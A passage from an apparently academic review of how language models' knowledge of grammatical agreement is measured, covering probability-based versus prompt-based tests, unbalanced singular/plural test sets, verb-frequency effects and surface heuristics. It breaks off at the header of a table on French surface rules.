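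Errors were concentrated among improbable verbs. For verbs after an object relative clause, BERT's model-weighted score was 91 percent over the model's whole distribution and 97 percent over the most probable 60 percent. Its equally weighted score was above 94 percent for verbs in the top 90 percent of the distribution, but below 80 percent for those in the bottom 0.001 percent.

A speaker who knows that a plural subject takes a plural verb can apply the rule to "jingle" as easily as to "be". A model that succeeds only with verbs it expects may have learned agreement partly verb by verb, rather than as a general rule. But the list includes verbs that make no sense with the subject, so the model must sometimes rank two forms that are both nearly impossible in context. A low score when all verbs count equally is therefore weaker evidence against a general rule than a similar score on ordinary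 verbs.

Another problem affects only left-to-right models. After "The officer", the word "experience" can be a plural verb or a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". GPT-2's probability for "experience" includes both readings, so comparing it with the probability for "experiences" counts the noun reading as an agreement error. Newman and colleagues note that this problem doesn't arise when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb. It may partly explain why GPT-2 scores only 86 percent on simple sentences.

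### The whole sentence

Comparing whole sentences can solve the "officer" problem, because the words after the verb then count too. If s₊ is the grammatical sentence and s₋ the ungrammatical one, the difference between their log-probabilities has two parts:

log P(s₊) − log P(s₋) = [log P(v₊ | c) − log P(v₋ | c)] + [log P(rest | c, v₊) − log P(rest | c, v₋)]

The first bracketed expression is the ordinary margin, and the second is how much the choice of verb changes the score of the words that follow.

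Suppose a model gives "experiences" a log-probability of −9.0 after "The officer" and gives "experience" −8.5. If only the verb is scored, the model fails the trial by 0.5. The next word, "joy", has a log-probability of −5.0 after "The officer experiences" but −9.0 after "The officer experience", where "experience" could be a noun and "joy" would rarely follow. Adding the log-probabilities of the two words gives −14.0 for "experiences joy" and −17.5 for "experience joy", so the model passes by 3.5 if both words are scored.

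Whole-sentence scores show which complete sentence the model assigns a higher probability, but they are less useful for measuring its prediction at the verb. Differences in the probabilities of later words can outweigh a small difference at the verb, which may explain why Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did no better than chance after relative clauses. If the two sentences differ at the verb, and nothing before it could make the wrong form grammatical, the probability at the verb is the more direct measure.

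Dividing a sentence's total log-probability by its number of tokens can make an agreement test less accurate. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 300 pairs of Ukrainian sentences that differ in subject-verb agreement. Average accuracy was 95.1 percent with the total and 88.6 percent with the average per token.

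Their results for the vocative, the form of a name that Ukrainian speakers use to address someone, were the opposite. The vocative usually has more tokens than the incorrect form, and averaging raised accuracy from 15.3 to 32.3 percent. Both figures are far below chance, so length explains only part of the models' preference for the incorrect form.

### Models that see both sides of the gap

Yoav Goldberg tested BERT's syntactic abilities in 2019. BERT's input includes the words on both sides of the hidden target, so a trial measures the probability BERT assigns to each form given the rest of the sentence. GPT-2 assigns these probabilities from the preceding words alone.

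Words after the gap can reveal the answer. In "The author near the guards ___ a doctor", "a doctor" suggests a singular verb, whatever the subject is. French has more such clues because adjectives agree too. In "Les clés du placard ___ perdues" (the keys to the cupboard are lost), "perdues" is plural. In "Les offres que le directeur a ___ sont intéressantes" (the offers that the director has accepted are interesting), "sont" and "intéressantes" are plural because they agree with "offres". A model could therefore copy their number to the missing participle without linking the participle to "offres".

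Words after the gap can also mislead a model. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the correct verb is singular, but the next verb, "are", is plural. In templates that use every combination of singular and plural nouns, a model that copied the number of the next verb would score about 50 percent. BERT scored 97 percent on verbs inside such clauses in Newman and colleagues' single-pair test, so it was not simply copying. A tester can avoid the problem by making sure that nothing after the gap varies with number, for example by ending the sentence with "here" or putting the target last.

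Scoring a whole sentence is harder with models that learned to fill gaps in text, because they don't compute the probability of a word given only the words before it. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) scored sentences with Flan-T5, a family of such models, by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the true words. The sum is called a pseudo-likelihood because it isn't the sentence's actual log-probability.

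In an agreement test, a pseudo-likelihood counts the same mismatch more than once. Take the sentence "The keys to the cabinet is lost". When "is" is hidden, a model that has learned agreement gives it a low probability because of "keys", and when "keys" is hidden, the model gives that word a low probability because of "is". The gap in score between the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence may therefore be larger than it would be in a left-to-right model with the same knowledge, so researchers can't compare the two models' gaps directly.

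Words split into several tokens are also harder to score, because a visible ending such as "s" makes the rest of the verb easy to guess. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) handles this by masking the pieces of words from left to right.

### Requiring both versions to be right

A model may pass a trial because it favours one form everywhere. The score in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* guards against this with its paired items. The model passes an item only if both of these hold:

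- After "The farmer near the clerks", P(knows) > P(know).
- After "The farmers near the clerk", P(know) > P(knows).

A system that flips a coin has a 50 percent chance of passing each trial and a 25 percent chance of passing both. The table compares the coin with an always-singular system and two surface rules.

| System | Singular subject | Plural subject | Score if the trials count separately | Score if both must be right |
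|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always singular | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Agree with the last noun | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agree with the first noun | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

According to the paper's appendix, a system that ignores the context but gives the two forms different probabilities would score 50 percent. That is correct if each trial counts separately. Under the criterion stated in the appendix, however, the system would score zero, because it ranks the two forms in the same order after both prefixes.

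The stricter score greatly changes some published results. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored 56 percent after a subject relative clause, but 5 percent when the subject was singular and the attractor plural. If each item paired such a trial with its plural counterpart, the LSTM could pass at most 5 percent of the items, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

The pairing doesn't rule out every shortcut, as the first-noun rule's score shows. Each of these test suites also has only 20 to 30 items, so one item changes the score by three to five percentage points.

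A model can fail an item even when the subject's number affects its predictions. Suppose it assigns "knows" a probability of 0.020 and "know" 0.005 after "The farmer near the clerks", and 0.010 and 0.008 after "The farmers near the clerk". The plural subject made "know" more probable and "knows" less probable, but not by enough to overcome the model's general preference for "knows". The model passes the trial with the singular subject but fails the one with the plural subject, so it gets no credit for the item.

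For reflexive pronouns, the same study compares one word across two contexts. "Herself" has to be more probable after "The author next to the senators hurt" than after "The authors next to the senator hurt", and the reverse has to hold for "themselves". Each pronoun is compared only with itself, so how common it is doesn't matter. The model in the example above would pass this kind of test for agreement, since "knows" is more probable after "farmer" and "know" is more probable after "farmers". This is a good test of whether the subject affects the verb, but it doesn't show that the model would choose the right verb, which is why the study chose the other comparison for agreement.

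### Asking the model

All of these scores require the model's probabilities. Researchers can also ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. Hu and Levy illustrate the difference with the prefix "The keys to the cabinet". The probability method compares P(is) and P(are) after the prefix, while a prompt quotes the prefix and adds a question such as "What word is most likely to come next?". A good answer to the prompt depends on the model's ability to interpret the question and report on the quoted text, as well as on its knowledge of the agreement rule.

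*Testing AI performance on less frequent aspects of language* (Dentella, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) used prompts to test GPT-3 and concluded that the model was insensitive to the meaning behind the words. A larger study later that year, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023), asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" It used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, from eight constructions, and repeated each question ten times.

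The models were right 57.2 percent of the time and answered yes 74.7 percent of the time. The later version of GPT-3 answered yes 89.1 percent of the time, so it accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers also changed when the researchers repeated a question. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were accurate and consistent. The models did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences in only one of the eight constructions, plural attraction, which is the closest to an agreement test.

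#### Probabilities against prompts

Hu and Levy had already responded to the first of these papers by comparing the two methods. They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each pair, they compared the probabilities of the sentences and also tried three kinds of prompt. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts about one sentence at a time. The more a task and its prompt differed from predicting the next word, the less the answers matched the probabilities.

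Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a prompt does not prove that it lacks a rule. They suggest treating the model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, by analogy with linguists' distinction between what a speaker knows and what the speaker does on a given occasion. One could object that this simply defines competence as whichever method models do better on.

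In 2024, Hu and colleagues applied the argument to the data from the larger study. They wrote a matched sentence for each of the 80 and compared probabilities. The models were at or near 100 percent on every construction except center embedding (a clause inside a clause inside a clause), where people had been right only 47.1 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues think prompting underestimates the models, but they also repeated it with the exact instructions given to the human participants, which asked for the letter C or N. The preference for yes disappeared in every model but one. The two versions of GPT-3 remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

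#### Do pairs make the test too easy?

Evelina Leivada and colleagues replied that people don't need a matched sentence to recognise an error. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No good threshold exists, so in their view success on pairs overstates what the models know.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple theory of where sentences come from. A speaker first chooses a message m, with probability P(m). The speaker then makes an error with a small probability ε. Without an error, there is exactly one way to express the message. With an error, the result is usually one of K sentences that differ from the correct one in a single respect. The probabilities are then approximately:

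- grammatical sentence: P(m) × (1 − ε)
- ungrammatical sentence with one error: P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(m) and leaves K/ε. If errors occur in 1 percent of sentences and there are 20 possible errors, the grammatical sentence is 2,000 times as probable as its ungrammatical partner, whether the message is common or rare.

When two sentences have different messages, the message probability P(m) doesn't cancel. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but messages about an unnamed man are so much more common than messages about a Cordelia that a good model might give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. GPT-2 similarly gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge"; people rarely write about several moons. Agreement tests that change the subject instead of the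 verb risk this problem, because changing the subject also changes the most likely message.

The theory predicts that no threshold will work well, and Hu and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The models were right on about 80 percent of pairs. But when all the sentences were pooled and separated by probability, the separation was at most 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means perfect, even after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency.

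This explains how a model could have learned the grammar even without a threshold, but it doesn't prove that the model has. Leivada and colleagues are still right that people can judge single sentences. The theory implies that raw probability is the wrong quantity to compare with those judgments, since a sentence's probability depends mostly on what the sentence is about.

#### Newer models

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by comparing probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more did better with prompts. The claim that prompts underestimate a model's knowledge therefore doesn't hold for large models.

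The two methods still often disagreed on individual pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both methods were right 90 percent of the time, they would agree on 82 percent of the pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to about 86 or 87 percent. A model mostly gets different pairs wrong when it is prompted than when its probabilities are compared.

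They also checked whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If so, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. A prompt may well measure real knowledge of grammar, but it doesn't give access to the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

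In their 2026 study of Ukrainian, Babarytskyi and colleagues showed each model both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked which one was standard Ukrainian. They then swapped the sentences and asked again. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 percent of the pairs. These models nearly always chose the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for.

A model that favours one answer letter can still score well, because the researchers averaged its preference for the correct sentence over both orders of the pair. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3.0 in log-probability and the correct sentence by 0.1. When the correct sentence is A, the margin is 3.1, and when it is B, the margin is −2.9. The average is 0.1, so the pair counts as correct. This may be how one model achieved the third-highest accuracy on prompts in the study, although it chose the same sentence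 in both orders for fewer than one pair in five.

Averaged over all the models, accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 83.8 percent with prompts and 95.1 percent with probabilities. The largest models in the study had 12 billion parameters, so this fits with Song and colleagues' results for smaller models. But size did not separate the models that answered by content from those that answered by letter. A model with 4 billion parameters and further training to follow instructions chose consistently in two out of three pairs, while a 12-billion-parameter model without that training almost never did.

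The advantage of probabilities may also be specific to grammar. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested inferences about what a speaker implies, found no consistent advantage for either method.

Prompting is the only option for many commercial models because they don't return the probabilities of arbitrary tokens. OpenAI, for example, stopped returning them for one of its GPT-3.5 models. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) also argues for prompts because they are closer to how people use these systems, for instance to correct a text. It shows the model both sentences, because models tended to answer yes to questions about a single sentence, and averages three trials with the sentences in different orders. Reporting how often the answer stays the same when the order changes, as the Ukrainian study does, requires no extra questions and shows whether the average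 is meaningful.

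## Unbalanced test sets and frequent forms

In the French participle set, 65 percent of the targets are singular, so a system that always chose the singular would be 65 percent accurate. A model's accuracy should be compared with this baseline rather than with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The models in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* beat the baseline, with the LSTM scoring 80.8 percent and the transformer 93.5 percent. But both were less accurate on plural targets than on singular ones. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 96.4 percent on singular targets to 51.6 percent on plural ones, and the transformer's fell from 98.9 to 83.5 percent.

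### How the mix of targets changes a score

Overall accuracy weights the two numbers by their share of the trials. If s is the share of singular targets, then:

accuracy = s × (accuracy on singulars) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on plurals)

For the LSTM, overall accuracy is 0.651 × 96.4 + 0.349 × 51.6 = 80.8 percent. Balanced accuracy weights singular and plural accuracy equally. It is 74.0 percent for the LSTM, 91.2 percent for the transformer and 50 percent for the always-singular system.

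Subtracting balanced accuracy from ordinary accuracy shows how much the mix adds:

inflation = (s − ½) × (accuracy on singulars − accuracy on plurals)

This comes to 6.8 points for the LSTM and 2.3 for the transformer. An unbalanced test set therefore inflates the score of a model that is more accurate on the more common grammatical number. The inflation grows with the gap in accuracy between singular and plural, and is zero when there is no gap.

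The LSTM chose the plural form in 51.6 percent of the plural trials and in only 4 percent of the singular ones, so something in the prefix strongly affected its choice. Random guessing would have produced the plural about half the time in both. The LSTM also heavily preferred the singular, which it chose in about 80 percent of all trials.

The gap between singular and plural accuracy is smaller for subject-verb agreement, where always choosing the singular gets 70 percent right. Li and colleagues retrained both types of model and found that the LSTM got 98.0 percent of singular verbs and 85.9 percent of plural verbs right, while the transformer got 99.4 and 97.8 percent. On participles, the same transformers had a gap of 13 points.

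Some test sets have more plural targets than singular ones. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) used an English test set, taken from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, with 16,232 plural targets and 7,064 singular ones. An always-plural system would score 70 percent on it, and an always-singular system only 30. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still used a similar file of 29,985 sentences, of which 33.1 percent are singular. The right baseline is the share of whichever grammatical number is more common in the set, which readers can't work out unless the researchers report it.

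### The mirror set

To check whether their models had simply memorised the more frequent form of each participle, the French researchers built a mirror set. A program turned every plural item into a singular one and vice versa, so "Les offres que le directeur a acceptées" became "L'offre que le directeur a acceptée". The program changed only the noun, its adjectives and other modifiers, and the participle. The mirror set has 35 percent singular targets and 65 percent plural ones, the reverse of the original set.

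The table gives accuracy in percent. The balanced figures are calculated from the two rows above them.

| Targets | LSTM, original | LSTM, mirror | Transformer, original | Transformer, mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 96.4 | 90.6 | 98.9 | 91.8 |
| Plural | 51.6 | 43.5 | 83.5 | 75.8 |
| All | 80.8 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 81.3 |
| Balanced | 74.0 | 67.1 | 91.2 | 83.8 |

The LSTM lost 21.0 points and fell below the 65 percent that an always-plural system would score on the mirror set. The transformer lost 12.2 points. On nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, the LSTM lost only 2.7 points and the transformer only 0.9. The researchers found this contrast surprising and had no clear explanation for it.

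Much of the drop follows from the change in the mix alone. Suppose that each model had kept exactly its original accuracy on singulars and on plurals, and that only the proportions had changed. The predicted scores on the mirror set would be:

- LSTM: 0.349 × 96.4 + 0.651 × 51.6 = 67.2
- transformer: 0.349 × 98.9 + 0.651 × 83.5 = 88.9

The new mix therefore accounts for about 13.6 of the LSTM's 21.0 lost points and about 4.6 of the transformer's 12.2. I calculated these figures using only the published scores by grammatical number. The nonce set has the same mix as the original, so the mix cannot explain any drop in its scores.

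After the adjustment, the LSTM has lost 7.4 points and the transformer 7.6. Scores vary by one to three points between training runs, so these losses are effectively the same. The paper concludes that transformers are more robust to the bias against less frequent forms. The calculation suggests that the transformer's entire advantage in this comparison comes from its smaller gap between singulars and plurals.

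The remainder must come from the test items, which also changed. "L'offre qu'il a acceptée" (the offer that he accepted) is singular throughout. The version with a plural noun, "Les offres qu'il a acceptées", keeps the singular pronoun "il" and the singular auxiliary "a" directly before a plural participle. Likewise, "Les offres qu'ils ont acceptées" becomes "L'offre qu'ils ont acceptée", with plural words before a singular participle. Many sentences whose words had all matched the number of the correct form now contained words that conflicted with it, which would explain why accuracy fell on both singular and plural items. Some nouns are also rare in the other number. "La patience qu'il a montrée" (the patience that he showed) is ordinary French, while "les patiences qu'il a montrées" is odd. Nobody has measured how much each of these changes contributes.

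### Why a model might prefer the singular

The mix of targets belongs to the test and has no effect on what the model does in any one trial. The 45-point gap in the LSTM's original scores needs another explanation. Li and colleagues list three candidates and leave the choice open:

- Singular verbs are more frequent in the language.
- The balance of singular and plural differs from one construction to another.
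- The model represents the two numbers in different ways.

They cite a count in which third-person singular verbs occur five to ten times as often as plural ones in written French. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because their transformer was nearly as good on plural verbs as on singular ones. Participles are also unbalanced in another way, because the masculine singular, such as "accepté", is also the fixed form used without agreement. Training text therefore contains this form after "a" far more often than it contains an agreeing participle, and a model may well have learned mainly that the fixed form follows "a".

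Li and colleagues suggest an experiment that changes the relative frequency of singular and plural nouns in the training text. Wei and colleagues had done something similar for English verbs.

#### The frequency of a particular verb's forms

Wei and colleagues trained BERT models from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia so they could count every word the models had seen. Their main test set combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, such as "the [noun] of chaperones [verb] a long history". Using each noun and verb in both singular and plural gave 7,526,400 nonce sentences, half of them singular. A system that always picked the more frequent form of each verb would therefore be wrong half the time.

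BERT was wrong on 16.8 percent of these nonce sentences and 3.2 percent of the natural ones. Its error rate on the nonce sentences was 17.6 percent when the subject and verb had never occurred together in a training sentence and 15.6 percent when they had, so it had not simply memorised pairs of words.

The relative frequency of the two verb forms mattered far more. BERT was wrong 2.2 percent of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5 percent of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as frequent as the right one. For example, "combat" occurred 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, and BERT was wrong on 0.2 percent of the trials where "combat" was right and 79.6 percent of those where "combats" was right.

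These figures alone can't show that frequency causes the errors. "Combat" is also a common noun, and a verb form that is frequent overall also tends to be more frequent than its singular or plural counterpart. Wei and colleagues therefore chose 60 verbs, most of them rarely used as nouns, such as "emphasize" and "threaten". They removed every sentence containing these verbs from the training text, put back a controlled number of those sentences, and trained new models.

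In one experiment, each verb's singular and plural forms occurred equally often in training, from 1 to 10,000 times each. On nonce sentences, the error rate was about 50 percent after one occurrence of each form, 24 percent after 100 and 15 percent after 10,000. In the other experiment, the researchers fixed one form's frequency at 100 or 1,000 and varied the other's between 1 and 10,000. They varied the singular for 30 verbs and the plural for the other 30, so frequency was not tied to grammatical number. The model made more errors on a form when the verb's other form was more frequent, even though it had seen the form itself just as often.

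The researchers then trained two probing classifiers, which are small models that predict a property from another model's internal representations. One used BERT's representation of the gap in the sentence to predict whether the subject required a singular or a plural verb. The other predicted whether a verb form was singular or plural, with the subject hidden. When a verb's two forms were equally frequent, the classifiers' combined errors roughly matched BERT's agreement errors. BERT seems to fail on rare verbs mainly because it has not learned which form is singular and which is plural, and it needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn this.

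When one form of a verb was much more frequent than the other, the classifier for verb forms did no worse, but BERT still chose the common form, even though its representations contained the number of the rarer one. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT has a general rule that a strong preference can override or has no such rule for these verbs. Either way, an agreement test that includes such verbs partly measures how unequal the frequencies of their forms are.

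#### Singular as a default

A model can also prefer the singular where plural forms are more frequent. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. They used a method that divides the model's score for a verb into parts and attributes each to a phrase in the sentence or to the model's intercepts, which are constants that the network adds at each step, whatever the input.

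When the researchers kept only the contribution of the intercepts in the LSTM's gates, the model nearly always chose the singular verb. It was never right on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", which have a plural subject and a singular attractor, but it was right on 98.8 percent of those with a singular subject and a plural attractor. When the researchers left out every interaction with the intercepts, accuracy was 100 percent for the plural subjects and 60.5 percent for the singular ones. This LSTM needs evidence from a plural subject to choose a plural verb, and without it largely defaults to the singular.

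The plural forms of the tested verbs occurred more than five times as often as the singular forms in the training text. The intercepts in the model's output layer were accordingly higher on average for plural verbs, but the intercepts inside the network favoured the singular. The count is a rough measure if it is a count of word forms, because "greet" is also an infinitive, as in "to greet" and "will greet". Still, it rules out the explanation that the model prefers whichever form it saw more often.

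The percentages depend on how the method divides credit. With an alternative calculation, accuracy on simple singular sentences without the intercepts was 7.7 percent instead of 69.7 percent. Both calculations show the same asymmetry between singular and plural, and the researchers report similar results for a second LSTM.

Transformers seem to have a similar asymmetry. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for components of a model's internal states that mark a noun as plural. When they removed these components from a plural subject, Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) produced singular verbs. Adding them to a singular subject produced plural verbs, but this change was harder to induce. Components that marked singular nouns had less influence on the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks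 the plural and represents the singular mostly as the absence of that mark. They obtained similar results with Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

### What an average can hide during training

A model can prefer one verb form almost every time without this showing in its average score on a balanced test. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* found this by testing saved copies of Pythia models from many stages of training. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, and each size was trained ten times from different random starting points. The study scored each copy on English sentences in six conditions. The subject was singular or plural, and it stood directly before the verb, before a phrase with a singular noun, or before a phrase with a plural noun.

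Accuracy averaged over all six conditions hardly improved until somewhere between training steps 256 and 512, and then rose. Accuracy in the separate conditions changed much earlier and much more. With the verb "be", the models at first gave "is" a higher probability than "are" nearly every time, so accuracy was high for singular subjects and low for plural ones. Between about steps 128 and 512, the models began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy jumped for plural subjects, except those followed by a singular attractor, and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural attractor. After that, accuracy rose in all six conditions.

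A simplified calculation shows why the average moved so little. A system that always chooses "is" is right in three of the six conditions, or 50 percent. A system that agrees with the nearest noun is right in four, or 67 percent. Switching from the first system to the second lowers accuracy on singular subjects with plural attractors from 100 percent to zero, but raises the average by 17 points.

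With the other verbs, the early preference was for the plural. The cause appears to be frequency in the training text, where "is" occurs 2.5 times as often as "are", but "know" occurs 12 times as often as "knows" and "avoid" 22 times as often as "avoids". "Stimulate" is only about twice as frequent as "stimulates", and the early preference for it was much weaker. In a test that combined "be" with other verbs, two strong and opposite preferences could therefore offset each other, and even separate scores for singular and plural targets might look balanced.

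The order of events fits earlier findings on how language models learn. Chang and Bergen (2023) report in their survey, *Language Model Behavior*, that models early in training predict words in proportion to their overall frequency, and then according to the word immediately before. The Pythia study is exploratory. It covers only English, attractors only in prepositional phrases, and one family of fairly small models whose patterns varied somewhat between runs. These stages also take up a tiny part of a Pythia model's 143,000 training steps, so they are weak evidence about finished models. They do show that an average near 50 percent can come from a model that guesses, from one that always picks the same form, or from a mixture of the two.

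### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest correction is to test equal numbers of singular and plural targets. In the French set, that means discarding 20,701 singular sentences, or 30 percent of the total. In the treebank set, it would leave about 66 of the 104 sentences. Balanced accuracy gives singular and plural targets equal weight without discarding anything, but half of the score then depends on the smaller group. Neither method makes singular and plural trials equally hard. In the French set, simple rules based on word order tend to fail on the plural trials.

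Paired items go further, because each sentence appears in both the singular and the plural with the same surrounding words. The original and mirror sets together contain 68,497 such pairs. In the pooled published scores, the LSTM gets 94.4 percent of singulars and 46.3 percent of plurals right, and the transformer gets 96.4 and 78.5 percent. The preference for the singular therefore remains when the surrounding words match. But many of those words come from singular sentences, so the plural versions contain more misleading ones. Templates can balance the surrounding nouns too, as Marvin and Linzen's did. Pairs also allow the stricter score that requires the model to get both versions right.

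Few real sentences are suitable for pairing. Wei and colleagues examined 600 Wikipedia sentences and could use 56 of them as frames. They rejected 381 because other words revealed the number of the subject, such as "thinks" in "who thinks roses are red", and 36 because the automatic parse was wrong. The remaining sentences are cleaner than ordinary text but less representative of it.

Reporting accuracy separately for singular and plural targets takes almost no extra work, since every trial already has a known answer. Readers would then have seen that the LSTM's 80.8 percent included near-chance performance on a third of the trials. Scoring each combination of subject and attractor separately reveals more but requires more test sentences. The 2025 study tested 16 verbs, and six conditions for each would give 96 scores.

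Breaking results down by the frequency of each verb's forms is the most demanding remedy, because the tester needs the training text. Wei and colleagues had to train their own models, partly because one of the two collections used to train the original BERT was no longer public. The Pythia models were trained on a public collection, The Pile, and an online tool can count any word in it. If a model's training text is secret, the tester can only estimate the frequencies from another corpus. The estimates are least reliable for rare forms, where the models in these studies made the most errors.

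## Simple rules that find the right form without syntax

A system without syntax can pass many trials even on a test set with equal numbers of singular and plural targets, because the nouns before a verb usually indicate its number. In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg measured how well this works.

### What a network can do with only the nouns

Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentences with a present-tense verb from Wikipedia. They used 9 percent for training and 1 percent for tuning, and kept the other 90 percent for testing because difficult sentences are rare.

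The main model in Linzen et al. (2016) was an LSTM with 50 units. It was trained only to decide whether the next verb was singular or plural, with the correct answers given during training. This task is easier than predicting the next word, and the model got only 0.83 percent of the test sentences wrong. Always choosing the singular would have got 32 percent wrong.

They then trained the same kind of network on the nouns alone. For "The keys to the cabinet", its input would be "keys cabinet". It chose the wrong verb form 4.2 percent of the time with common nouns only, and 4.5 percent of the time when pronouns and names were included. The sequence of nouns is therefore enough to get about 95 percent of the verbs right.

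In harder sentences, the nouns alone don't determine the verb's number. "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy" have the same nouns in the same order, but the next verb agrees with "toys" in the first and "boy" in the second. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the network that received every word made 6.5 percent errors on singular subjects and 5.4 percent on plural ones, while the noun-only networks made between 40 and 46 percent. With four attractors, the full network made 17.6 percent errors and the noun-only networks up to 84 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so noun-only networks with error rates near 84 percent must mostly have followed the attractors.

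The full network also relied heavily on small words such as "that". Among sentences with exactly one attractor, its error rate was 3.2 percent without a relative clause and 9.9 percent when a relative clause began with a word like "that". The rate rose to 25 percent when the relative clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill". Some of its other mistakes looked like errors of word class. It chose a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", possibly because it treated "drives" as a plural noun.

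Linzen and colleagues also trained an ordinary language model of the same size and compared the probabilities it gave to the two verb forms. It was wrong on 6.78 percent of the sentences, more often than the noun-only networks. The comparison favours the noun-only networks, since they were trained only to predict number, while the language model had to use its 50 units to predict every word. But a much larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters, also made errors on 28.5 percent of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn agreement.

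### Larger LSTMs and the first noun

That conclusion didn't last. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) trained LSTM language models of several sizes on the same Wikipedia sentences. The table gives error rates in percent by number of attractors. Kuncoro and colleagues read the figures marked "about" off a chart in the 2016 paper.

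| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | 6.8 | 32.6 | about 50 | about 65 | about 70 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 50 units | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 150 units | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 350 units | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |

Kuncoro and colleagues stress network size, and errors on sentences with several attractors do fall steeply as the network grows. But size can't be the only factor. Their 50-unit model made a quarter as many errors with one attractor as the 50-unit model from 2016, so the training settings must have mattered too. They also reran Google's model and got 8.0 percent errors with one attractor, where Linzen and colleagues had got 28.5 percent. Both groups sampled 500 sentences for each number of attractors, and neither replaced rare words, so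 the descriptions of the two procedures don't explain the gap.

A network that builds a tree of phrases as it reads the sentence did better still. Over ten training runs, its error rate on sentences with four attractors averaged 8.9 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the best LSTM. It was slightly worse than the LSTM on sentences with no attractor or only one. An LSTM that received the same trees as a string of brackets and labels did not improve. So building phrases into the network's structure could reduce the errors that the LSTM still made.

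But counting attractors tests a model against only some of the surface rules. Attractors make the last-noun rule fail, but the subject is usually still the first noun, so a first-noun rule keeps working however many attractors there are. Kuncoro, Dyer, Hale and Blunsom raised this point in a separate 2018 conference poster, and *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* used it as the starting point for a longer list of rules. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) also describes evidence that LSTMs may owe part of their success to carrying forward the number of the first noun.

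An LSTM that used only the first noun would do equally well with one attractor and with four. Kuncoro and colleagues' best LSTM wasn't following this rule, because its error rate rose from 3.0 percent with one attractor to 13.8 percent with four. Jia (2019), summarising this literature for a Stanford reading group, reports Goldberg's finding that BERT, whose input includes the words after the verb, made 3 to 4 percent errors whether there were one, two, three or four attractors. This result is harder to interpret because either a structural rule or the first-noun rule would produce a flat error rate.

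### Five surface rules for French

The 2021 study of French participles tested four surface rules, and Li and colleagues later added a fifth, which uses the noun before "que". The table applies each rule to the prefix "Les offres que le directeur a" (the offers that the director has), which requires a plural participle. The last two columns give each rule's accuracy (%) on the participle set and on the matching subject-verb agreement set.

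| The target agrees with | Deciding words in the example | Choice | Participles | Subject-verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
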